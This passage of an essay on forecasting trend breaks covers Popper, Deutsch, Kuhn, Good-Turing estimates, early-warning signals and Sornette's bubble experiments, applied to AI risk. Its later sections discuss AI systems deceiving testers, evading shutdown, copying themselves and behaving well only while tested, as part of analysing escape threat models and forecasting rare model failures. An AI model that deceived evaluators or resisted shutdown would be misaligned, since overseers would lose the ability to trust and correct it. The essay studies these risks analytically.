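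The logic is fair, but the point matters little here because everyone in the debate about AI expects new discoveries. The same article makes a stronger objection, which is that somebody might know one important development in advance even if nobody can know them all. A forecaster of AI catastrophe doesn't claim to know the whole history of the century. Yudkowsky has argued that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to Garry Kasparov without being able to predict his moves. The example shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps towards it aren't. But chess has fixed rules and Kasparov has a long record of wins, and forecasts about AI have no equivalent of either.

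### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has developed Popper's argument. *The Unknowable Future* explains his distinction between a *prediction*, which is a conclusion drawn from a good explanation, and a *prophecy*, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from explaining what it is supposed to.

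In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gave Walker the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. They would have left out nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could be used to produce energy. If they had somehow learned about it, they might have predicted that the world would need much less fossil fuel by the middle of the century, and that carbon dioxide wouldn't build up in the atmosphere. They would still have been wrong, because they couldn't have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

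Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Deutsch told Walker that we should "absolutely not" use such numbers to decide which risks to address. He makes an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt, because astronomers can calculate the chance of one hitting the earth from a good explanation of how these asteroids move.

Followers of Deutsch have used this argument against *AI 2027*, whose dates depend on research ideas that nobody has had yet. Deutsch himself goes further and thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) would first require a breakthrough in philosophy that explains how people create explanations (reported in Velthoven and Marcus, 2024, *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*). He writes that expecting AGI without that breakthrough is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build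 them tall enough.

*AGI isn't close*, an essay based on Popper and Deutsch, concludes that all the fear surrounding AGI is unnecessary, but that is also a forecast about future knowledge. If nobody can know what researchers will discover, nobody can rule out that they will find out how to build AGI next year, or that today's methods will be enough. Natural selection produced human minds without anyone understanding them, so it is at least possible to build something before explaining it. Deutsch could answer that he offers an explanation of what creativity requires, without predicting when AGI will arrive. In that case his view is a conjecture, open to the same kind of criticism as Yudkowsky's conjectures about how very capable systems would behave.

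Deutsch's optimism has the same problem. Bostrom compares invention to drawing beads from an urn, where white beads are beneficial technologies and a black bead would destroy civilisation. Deutsch replies that each white bead reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient, so we should draw faster. He may be right, but this is a claim about what undiscovered knowledge will do. He adds that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilisation. Since a clean record proves nothing on his own terms, he is right to present this as an argument on his opponents' terms.

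Deutsch doesn't reject every forecast of a break, though. He praises *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, an essay by the dissident Andrei Amalrik, because it explained why the Soviet system couldn't last. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Amalrik was right that the system was weak, but he expected a war with China to help bring it down, and that war never came. If his essay counts as prediction, a forecast of AI catastrophe might too, depending on how good its explanation is.

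### Laws and trends

Vaden Masrani has used Popper to argue against *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that astronomers and climate scientists already make long-run predictions. Climate policy depends on social, economic and technological changes that are unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet we don't conclude that we should do nothing. Daniel thinks that predicting dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate of 2100 but the same kind of problem. Climate scientists extend current data, and AI forecasters can similarly estimate what a computer as powerful as a brain would cost in a given year if Moore's law continued.

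Masrani replies in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts because they use physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, which hold everywhere and always. AI forecasts use trends, which stop when the conditions behind them change. One example he gives of confusing trends with laws is *The Population Bomb*, which predicted famines in the 1970s by assuming that population would keep growing exponentially and that technology wouldn't improve. He objects only to extending a trend arbitrarily far, not to all extrapolation.

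Masrani is right that how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide is a matter of physics, and Daniel is right that how much people will emit by 2100 depends on politics and inventions. Climate scientists therefore make conditional forecasts, one for each path that emissions might take.

AI forecasters can do the same, for example by predicting what would happen if systems reached a certain capability. But they have nothing like the physics of carbon dioxide to support the claim that the outcome would follow. Researchers have measured how AI performance improves with computing power, but this is only a trend, and no known law determines how capable a system must be to escape human control. This is a very large difference, even if Daniel can call it one of degree.

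Popper also anticipated the charge of structural blindness. He wrote that the historicist believes so firmly in his favourite trend that he "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change". This criticism applies to someone who extrapolates a doubling time to superintelligence without asking what keeps the trend going. It applies equally to someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity, unless they can explain why the causes of slow diffusion will last.

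### Can anyone predict the rate of discovery?

Forecasters might be able to predict how often researchers will make discoveries, even if nobody can predict what those discoveries will be. Chip engineers planned around Moore's law for decades without knowing which inventions would keep it going. Deutsch would object, because he says in a passage that *The Unknowable Future* quotes that a good explanation can't predict even the probability of an outcome when new knowledge will affect it.

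Popper's argument doesn't support a ban that wide. He argued that it is contradictory to know the content of a discovery before anyone has made it. Expecting a field to produce about ten important discoveries a year isn't contradictory, because that expectation doesn't include the content of any of them. The estimate could be wrong if funding runs out or AI takes over the research, but those are ordinary ways for a forecast to fail, and logic can't settle whether they will happen. Popper's admirers disagree about how much his argument rules out. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani argues that we can, against Brett Hall, a well-known interpreter of Deutsch, who says we can't.

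A rate of discovery is of limited use, however. Suppose AI researchers make ten major discoveries a year, and one in 20 makes AI easier to control. We would expect five such discoveries in a decade. Whether five are enough depends on what they are, which nobody can know. The rate is enough to predict that AI progress will slow, but predicting that a discovery will prevent a catastrophe, or that none will come in time, also requires knowing something about the content.

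### Anomalies

A researcher who can't predict the next paradigm might still notice that the present one is failing. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, described how this happens in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most of the time, scientists do *normal science*, using the paradigm's methods to solve puzzles within it. Now and then they get a result that doesn't fit, an *anomaly*. They usually put it aside or explain it later without changing anything important. If the best people in the field fail for long enough to explain a serious anomaly, a *crisis* begins, in which scientists argue about fundamentals and try out rival theories. A *revolution* happens when they adopt a new paradigm.

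Not every crisis ends in a revolution. Kuhn thought that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. Without a replacement, they may solve the problem with the old methods or leave it for a later generation.

To predict a revolution from inside a paradigm, one would have to know which anomalies will lead to it. In the 19th century, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each assumed that Newton was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune.

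Mercury's orbit also differed from Newton's predictions, turning about 43 seconds of arc (roughly an eightieth of a degree) too far per century. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the sun, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times. The first anomaly led to one of the paradigm's greatest successes and the second was a sign that the paradigm would fall, but he couldn't have told from the orbits which was which.

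According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. The case of Mercury supports his view, since astronomers kept the theory for more than 50 years after Le Verrier's second proposal.

Even the person who discovers an anomaly can miss its importance. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the supposed medium of light, the ether, a result that relativity later explained. Yet in 1894 Michelson said that physicists had found all of the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of new discoveries replacing them was "exceedingly remote".

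AI developers face a similar uncertainty when they catch a system deceiving its testers. They can treat the deception as a puzzle that better training will solve, as with Uranus, or as evidence that their approach to training can't make such systems safe, as with Mercury. A crisis would be easier to recognise than a decisive anomaly, because researchers would be openly unhappy with their methods and arguing about basic assumptions. A crisis would be a reason to expect some change, but it wouldn't show whether that change would make AI safer.

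### Theories nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists regularly fail to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the ones they accept. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. His main cases are 19th-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. Scientists later adopted theories that the earlier evidence supported just as well, but that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

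An argument by elimination works only if its list of possibilities is complete. A forecaster might conclude that controlling a superintelligent AI is impossible because each of four methods would fail, and a critic might conclude that we are safe because each of four ways the AI could escape can be blocked. Stanford's evidence suggests that such lists are often incomplete, but we can't use it to work out what is missing, or whether anything is missing from either of these two lists.

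Bayesian reasoners assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them with evidence. They try to allow for theories nobody has thought of by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, which says that none of the theories on their list is true. But to update, they need to know how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. The catch-all doesn't give the evidence a definite probability, because it covers many possible theories that would predict different things.

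Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to "the trend holds", 30% to "progress hits a known bottleneck", and 10% to the catch-all. The forecaster then sees a result that had a 50% chance if the trend holds and 10% if there is a bottleneck. The updated probabilities of all three also depend on how likely the result was under the catch-all, which nobody knows.

| Probability of the result on the catch-all | Trend holds | Known bottleneck | Catch-all |
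|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | 70% | 7% | 23% |

In every row, the trend is ten times as likely as the bottleneck. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore suggested that scientists compare the theories they have instead of trying to calculate each one's overall probability. This works for choosing between two theories of gravity, but it is less helpful to a minister who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, because that probability also depends on catastrophes and rescues that nobody has imagined.

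### Grue

Distrust of trends does not justify predicting a break, as a puzzle in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows. Goodman calls an object *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before t, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that the next emerald dug up after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

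The same trick works with any trend. Here t falls at the end of year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling continues | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Doubling until t, then no growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Doubling until t, then collapse | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

At the end of year 4, all three hypotheses fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind from before t would never distinguish them. Endless other hypotheses fit too, one for every date and every path afterwards. So the past being compatible with a break next year is no evidence that one will happen.

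It isn't evidence for continued doubling either. We need a further reason to prefer one row to another, and Goodman's answer was habit. People have long used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*. But the turkey's expectation of breakfast is also well entrenched, and it eventually turns out to be wrong.

Deutsch's requirement that an explanation be hard to vary is a better test of a predicted break. If a forecaster says AI progress will stop in 2029 but could change the date to 2034 without changing the rest of the argument, the date is arbitrary. The hypothesis "the farmer feeds the turkey until just before Thanksgiving and then kills it" has the same form as grue, but the farmer raises turkeys to sell for a holiday meal, which explains both the break and its date. A forecast that AI progress will stop or that AI will escape control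 needs a reason like this.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Turing, whose technique Popper borrowed for his proof, also found a way to estimate how likely it is that the next observation will be of an unknown kind. He worked with the statistician I. J. Good on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the method and gave Turing much of the credit. Suppose someone has caught N animals at random and has seen n₁ species exactly once. Then the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

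n₁ / N.

To see why, suppose we take one animal out of the sample. Its species is missing from the rest exactly when it was seen only once. If we do this for every animal in turn, the share whose species is missing from the rest is n₁/N. The next animal we observe is in much the same position as the one we took out.

Good says the method also applies to vocabulary, chess openings and proneness to accidents. Suppose investigators have recorded the causes of 200 accidents involving AI systems, and 12 of those causes have occurred only once. The chance that the next accident has a cause nobody has recorded before is about 12/200, or 6%. The chance that at least one of the next ten accidents has such a cause is about 46%. With only 12 causes that occurred once, the 6% could easily be off by two or three percentage points, but it estimates how likely a surprise is without anyone having to guess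 what the surprise would be.

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, asks how a Bayesian could justify giving a probability to something they have never thought of. Encountering such a thing is different from seeing an event they had considered and judged impossible. An explorer in unfamiliar country may expect crows and then come across a giant panda, having had no earlier belief about pandas to update.

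Zabell's answer starts with a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. If people knew of t kinds before they started and have since made N observations, the chance of a new kind is

1 / (N + t + 1).

Zabell shows that an urn gives the same result. It starts with one black ball and t balls of different colours. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour, or with one of a new colour if the ball they drew was black. Common colours therefore become more common, and new ones appear less and less often.

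De Morgan didn't justify his rule, but Zabell found a justification in later work by the mathematician John Kingman. The investigator assigns probabilities to patterns of repetition, such as "the first and seventh accidents had the same cause, and the second had a different one", instead of to particular kinds. An investigator can have a view about what share of accidents the most common cause accounts for without knowing what that cause is. Kingman's mathematics turns such views into a probability that the next observation is of a new kind. If no kinds are known at the start, that probability is θ/(N + θ), where θ is the weight of the black ball.

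For the 200 accidents, a weight of 1 gives about a 0.5% chance of a new cause, while a weight of about 13 gives the 6% from Good's formula. The weight expresses how varied someone expects the causes to be, and the 12 one-off causes are evidence that they are quite varied. So Popper was right that we can't know in advance what we will discover, but we can sometimes estimate the chance that it will be something new.

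The estimate doesn't include the size of the surprise. An accident with a new cause counts once whether it delays a delivery or kills a million people. The formula therefore omits the most important factor when harm has a fat tail.

The formula's result also depends on how investigators sort the accidents. It gives 100% if they describe each cause in enough detail to make all 200 unique, and zero if they file everything under "software error". As with grue, the data don't determine which categories to use, but investigators should at least choose them before they count.

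Good's most serious limitation is his assumption of random sampling from one fixed population. The turkey has seen the same kind of day 1,000 times and no kind of day just once, so Good's formula puts the chance of a new kind at zero. (Good warns that the method works best when n₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, is large.) For a turkey that knew about feeding from the start, De Morgan's rule gives 1 in 1,002, as does Laplace's. Neither figure accounts for the farmer's plans. Similarly, 200 accidents with today's AI systems may reveal little about systems that can do things today's can't.

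Investigators can check whether the population has changed by applying the formula to their first 100 accidents. If nine causes occurred exactly once among these, about nine of the next 100 accidents should have causes not seen in the first 100. If 25 do, the population has probably changed. But investigators would learn this only after the new kinds of accident had begun.

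## What would a forecaster have to know to foresee a break?

To warn people before a new kind of accident begins, investigators would need information that a list of past accidents doesn't contain. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, set out six conditions for forecasting a break in an economic series, and the conditions apply just as well to other breaks:

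1. The break is predictable, because its causes exist before it happens.
2. There is information about those causes.
3. Forecasters have that information when they make the forecast.
4. Their model uses it.
5. They have a workable method for choosing the right model.
6. Their forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and they know how uncertain the forecasts are.

All six have to hold, so a forecaster who meets five of them can still miss the break.

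### A tsunami and a financial crisis

On 26 December 2004, an undersea earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The earthquake was caused by stress that had built up along the fault. Researchers later showed that the stress in that region was measurable, but nobody had the measurements at the time.

The wave was much easier to predict than the earthquake. A tsunami travels at a speed of √(g × d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the depth of the water. In an ocean 4 km deep this is about 710 km/h, so people on a coast 1,400 km away have about two hours to leave the beach. Countries around the Pacific already had sensors and models that could predict when a wave would arrive, but the Indian Ocean had no such sensors. A satellite happened to measure the wave two hours after the earthquake, but nobody analysed the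 data until days later. Forecasters knew the physics and lacked only timely information, which an Indian Ocean warning system now provides.

Castle and colleagues consider the financial crisis of 2007–2010 a harder case. Some of its causes were already in place, such as risky mortgages and heavy borrowing by banks, but others were decisions that officials could have made differently. The bank Bear Stearns merged with JPMorgan when it got into trouble, but the US authorities let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt a few months later. Banks had kept enormous loans off their balance sheets, and outsiders found out too late. Even with all these facts, economists would have needed a model that combined them, and they disagree about how to choose one. Any forecast would have had very wide margins of error for the date, size and even direction of the break.

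Castle and colleagues admit that they have no clear example of anyone forecasting an economic break before it happened. They think economists should keep trying, and cite volcano forecasting as an example of progress. Over about 50 years, scientists went from looking for patterns in past eruptions to modelling the physical processes that cause them, and they now state their forecasts as probabilities.

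### Regular forces and the drivers of breaks

Castle and colleagues divide the relevant information into two sets. J describes the regular forces that economists put in their models, and K describes whatever changes how those forces work, such as new laws, inventions and wars.

For example, how much money people in Britain want to hold normally depends on incomes, prices and interest rates, which belong to J. The Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on accounts that customers could withdraw from at any time. People then wanted to hold more money at the same incomes and prices. The act belongs to K, and anyone could have read about it in a newspaper, but an economist who looked only at the usual data series wouldn't have seen it.

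In simplified form, the expected outcome is

h₀(J) + h₁(K),

where h₁(K) is zero in ordinary years and changes when there is a break. This makes h₁ very hard to estimate from the past, because a record of ordinary years contains no information about it.

Castle and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation. A series hovers around zero for 94 periods. In period 95, a second variable starts pushing it up by an average of 4 per period, and it begins to climb towards 20. A forecaster who had suspected this variable and included it in the model from the start would have estimated its effect at about zero, which was correct until period 95. Several periods later, the estimate would still be close to zero, because the 94 quiet periods outweigh the few new ones.

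Without advance knowledge of the break, every method in the simulation misses it by about 4. Afterwards, the forecaster can make a crude correction by adding the latest error to the next forecast, which cuts the average error to nearly zero within one period. An inflation forecaster can live with one bad miss followed by a quick correction, but the correction doesn't help if the first miss is a catastrophe.

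Sometimes the regular forces alone are enough to predict a break. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 is bankrupt once its assets lose more than 5% of their value, and a loss of that size needn't be unusual. According to Castle and colleagues, a fall of around 5% may have been enough to bankrupt Lehman. An analyst who knows how much the bank owes can see the danger in ordinary data, but not from the bank's record of surviving past losses alone.

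Whether a break is predictable also depends on the observer, as with the turkey and the butcher. On 6 October 1769, a Maori looking out to sea from New Zealand had no way to predict the arrival of Captain Cook, whose ship carried cannons and other things that Maori had no words for. An observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have predicted it, though a hidden rock could still have sunk the ship first.

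### Forecasts that defeat themselves

People who act on a forecast of a break may prevent the break and make the forecast look wrong, as could have happened with Fauci's warning about Covid-19 infections. Castle and colleagues give the example of a driver who has the brakes repaired after a mechanic's warning and soon has to make an emergency stop. The brakes work, but that doesn't make the warning wrong, because it was about what would happen if nobody repaired them.

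Suppose a forecaster thinks an accident has a 40% chance if nobody acts and a 2% chance if people take precautions. If both numbers are right and people take precautions, there is a 98% chance of no accident, and the forecaster will probably look like an alarmist. To distinguish this forecaster from one who made up the 40%, we need evidence other than the outcome. A mechanic can show the customer the worn brake discs. Programmers who repaired software before 2000 could show that the old code would have misread the date.

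### Early-warning signals

Forecasters who don't know what drives a break may still be able to tell that a system is becoming fragile. Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs of this near a *tipping point*, where a small push can move a system into a different state that it doesn't easily leave. As a system approaches some kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern scientists call *critical slowing down*.

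In a simple model, random shocks of strength s keep pushing a quantity away from its normal level, and it returns at rate r. After one time step, a share e^(−r) of a disturbance remains. This share is also the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. The variance, which measures how widely the values spread, is s²/(2r).

| Recovery rate r | Autocorrelation | Variance if s = 1 | Time steps to recover halfway |
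|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5 | 6.9 |

When r falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. Scientists can measure both without knowing what is weakening the system. They should check both, because stronger shocks would also raise the variance but would not change the autocorrelation.

The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. In 2011 they reported that warning signals had appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and his colleagues found slower fluctuations before eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past.

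The lake is the stronger evidence, because Carpenter's team planned the disturbance in advance and had a second lake for comparison. Dakos's team looked only at records that ended in a shift. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 why this can mislead. They simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point and picked out the runs that shifted by chance alone. These runs often showed the supposed warning signals, because a series of random pushes in the same direction looks like slow recovery. So even if a signal appears before most shifts, it may often be a false alarm.

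The signals are also faint at first. When r falls from 1 to 0.8, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.45. With 100 observations, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so scientists couldn't reliably tell this rise from noise. If they treated every such rise as a warning, they would raise false alarms about many healthy systems.

Other breaks give no such signal, because a large enough shock can tip even a system that recovers quickly. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen argued in 2010 that this is how Greenland's climate abruptly warmed during the last ice age. The turkey's feedings wouldn't show critical slowing down either, because the farmer feeds it regularly until the end.

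### Dragon-kings

Didier Sornette thinks that some of the largest extremes are easier to predict than smaller ones. When extremes follow a Pareto distribution, the same process may produce both small and giant events, so a giant event can look like any other when it starts. Sornette uses the term "dragon-king" for an extreme that is too large to fit this pattern because a separate mechanism amplified it. One of his examples is Paris, which is much larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. Someone who understands the mechanism might be able to see it working before the extreme occurs.

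Sornette has mostly applied this idea to financial bubbles. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) looks for the causes of a crash in the years before it, whereas efficient market theorists hold that crashes happen when bad news arrives. The paper defines a bubble as a period in which a price's growth rate is increasing. Investors imitate one another, so a rising price attracts buyers who make it rise faster.

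Sornette's group describes such a bubble with the formula

ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ).

P is the price, t is time, and t_c is the most likely date for the bubble to end. The term with B describes the accelerating rise. The cosine adds oscillations that come faster as t_c approaches, for example with peaks 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before it. The group fits the formula's seven parameters, including t_c, to past prices.

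Sornette's early record was mixed. Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* reports that he correctly predicted a recovery of Japan's Nikkei index in 1999, but that his 2002 forecast for the US stock market in 2003 and 2004 was wrong. According to the investment site CXO Advisory, he suspended his forecasts in December 2004 and acknowledged the failure.

Critics also complained that they couldn't test the method. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen (2001) conceded that they hadn't stated a precise procedure for predicting crashes, but argued that nobody should reject the model after one failure. Feigenbaum replied in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that nobody could reproduce their results while they kept the details secret.

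### The Financial Bubble Experiment

In November 2009, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began an experiment that dealt with part of this criticism. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) describes how the group wrote down each forecast but published only its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone edits the document. About six months later, the group released the documents for anyone to check against the fingerprints, so it couldn't rewrite a forecast or hide a failure.

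Sealing the forecasts also kept them from affecting prices. MIT Technology Review (2010) warned that public predictions of a collapse could make prices fall violently, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

For each asset, the group gave a window that it thought had a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble, and a wider one with a 90% chance.

| Asset | 60% window | What happened, by the group's account |
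|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped in the forecast period, with an 11% fall later |
| European corporate bond index | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had slowed one to two months before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | The price fell 13% in 68 days |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | The price fell 12%, then recovered, and the bubble continued |

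The group counted Brazil and gold as successes. Swissinfo reported that all four assets changed clearly within the window or shortly before it, but the group claimed less than that for cotton.

The experiment's main weakness is that the group didn't define success in advance. A bubble could end in a crash or just level off, and the group was still looking for a way to score its forecasts when it sealed them. The experiment also tested mostly moderate bubbles. Great crashes happen once or twice a decade, and Sornette and colleagues note that collecting enough of them would take longer than an academic career. The results therefore provide little evidence about dragon-kings, even if they support the method for smaller bubbles.

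In the second round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) identified seven bubbles and gave windows for four. In the third round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave windows for 25. They later graded 23 of these 25 forecasts on a scale they called "somewhat subjective", giving 15 the best score, five the middle score and three the worst.

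The 15 successes out of 25 are much weaker evidence than 15 independent ones would be, because a single bad week in world markets could make most of the forecasts look right. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data the group used. The wider windows for 23 of the 25 included Friday 12 November 2010, two days after that data ended.

The formula is also poor at dating a crash. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, found that the crash date, t_c, is among the parameters that the data determine least well. Changing it along with some of the others barely affects how well the curve fits past prices.

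They generated artificial prices from the formula and added realistic noise. From about 60 trading days before the crash, the average estimate of its date matched the true date. But a forecaster has only one price history, and the standard deviation of an estimate from one history was about half the time remaining. With 60 days left, the 95% range ran from that same day to 120 days later. The test was also favourable because the artificial prices followed the formula, which real prices may not. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues found no convincing theory behind the formula and very few crashes to test it on.

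Brée and colleagues also checked a claim that the method rarely gives false alarms. Its supporters had found five bubbles in the US S&P 500 index between 1950 and 2008 and said that each preceded a well-known crash. Brée and colleagues counted every fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks as a crash and found 12, including only two of the supporters' five. By this definition, the method gave three false alarms and missed ten crashes.

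A correct forecast that a bubble will burst can be useless if the date is uncertain. The economist Silvio Borner told Swissinfo that investors who bet against a bubble too early can lose everything, even if they are right that it is a bubble. The same forecast could be more useful to a bank regulator, since requiring banks to hold larger reserves may be sensible even if the crash is a year away.

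### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Researchers can test the same language model on as many prompts as they can afford, whereas they can't rerun the stock market. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such testing to forecast failures too rare to appear in an ordinary safety test. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions, so a fault that the test misses can still occur many times a day.

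A single answer reveals little about how close the model came to giving a harmful one. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe if someone tries it once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*.

They then look at the worst prompts. Let q be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. −ln q tends to shrink as a power law in n, so it falls by the same factor for every tenfold increase in n. In the invented example below, the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

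| Number of prompts n | −ln q | Chance that the worst prompt produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The method comes from extreme value theory, which was also used in the calculations for the Dutch dykes. Jones and colleagues fitted the relationship to the ten worst prompts in the test and extended it. In one comparison, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. For requests about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

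They also tested behaviour that matters more for loss of control. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sets of instructions instead of the worst ones, was off by 0.12.

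This is good evidence that developers can forecast some failures before seeing them, but the test was easier than the problem that worries Yudkowsky. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, both used the same kind of prompts, and the model didn't change. In Castle and colleagues' terms, the regular forces J stayed the same and nothing in K intervened. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it would do with access to real computers. The method can help a developer estimate how often today's model will fail when many more people use it, but not what next year's model will do with new abilities.

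### Will AI suddenly escape human control?

We can apply the six conditions to the first time people try to shut down an AI system and permanently fail.

People disagree about whether a forecaster could predict the break. An AI's escape would have earlier causes, including how developers trained the system, what it could do and which computers it could reach. But it might also depend on a late decision, as the 2008 financial crisis depended on letting Lehman fail, or on a discovery not yet made. Deutsch would say that the need for new knowledge makes prediction impossible. Yudkowsky would answer that one can predict who will win a chess game without predicting the moves.

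Forecasters have some information about the causes of a break. Researchers can measure what AI systems can do, whether they deceive testers and how they respond to correction. But they don't know what level of ability would be enough for a permanent escape. They are like an analyst who can track the value of a bank's assets but doesn't know how much the bank owes.

Forecasters outside AI companies often don't get the information in time, because much of it is held inside the companies, just as the banks' hidden loans were. People disagree about whether the companies have it. A geological fault doesn't behave differently when it is measured, but an AI system able to escape might recognise a test and behave well until the test was over. If so, good test results would be least reliable when the danger was greatest.

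**Does a model use the information?** Jones and colleagues have a model for how often a known system will choose a bad answer, but nobody has a formula that turns such measurements into the probability of a permanent escape. A formula of that kind exists for tsunamis, whose speed can be calculated from the depth of the ocean. Forecasters of an escape can multiply the probabilities of several steps, but they have to estimate most of those probabilities by judgement.

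**Is there a method for choosing the model?** This condition is unmet. Castle and colleagues say forecasters need at least one past shift to estimate a threshold, and no permanent escape has occurred. They do describe a partial workaround. When Britain allowed interest on more bank accounts, economists used a learning curve estimated in the United States to forecast how quickly people would respond.

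AI researchers could similarly study temporary failures, in which a system gets around its restrictions and people regain control. If people took longer to regain control after each comparable failure, this might be a crude version of critical slowing down. But a system could also go from easily controlled to uncontrollable in one step, and the word "suddenly" in the claim suggests that it would.

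Forecasts of AI catastrophe aren't accurate enough to give a date, and nobody can show that their stated probabilities are well calibrated. Whether they are accurate enough to justify a precaution depends on what it costs, since people who disagree widely about the risk can still agree to fund a cheap safety measure.

No forecaster can currently meet all six conditions for an escape. This is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but it isn't evidence that people will stay in control. The Maori on the shore couldn't have met them either, even though Cook was already on his way. Anyone who confidently predicts that control will last also needs to know what could end it, because their forecast assumes that h₁(K) will stay at zero.

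## How often do trends break, and how can one tell?

A record of ordinary years can't show how often something like a new law or invention will interrupt them, so forecasters can look instead at how often trends in other technologies have broken. This gives a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of event happens in a stated class of comparable cases.

The research group AI Impacts (2015) collected cases of abrupt technological progress to see whether AI was likely to progress abruptly too. It gathered about 90 suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden jumps. It had examined 38 trends by its 2021 update.

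AI Impacts (2019) measures a jump by how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate:

size of jump in years = (new record − old record) / (average yearly progress before) − (years since the old record).

The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. It then rose from about 30 kelvin in 1986 to over 90 in 1987. At the old rate, a 60-degree rise would have taken about 146 years instead of one. AI Impacts, using more exact figures, calls this a jump of 140 years.

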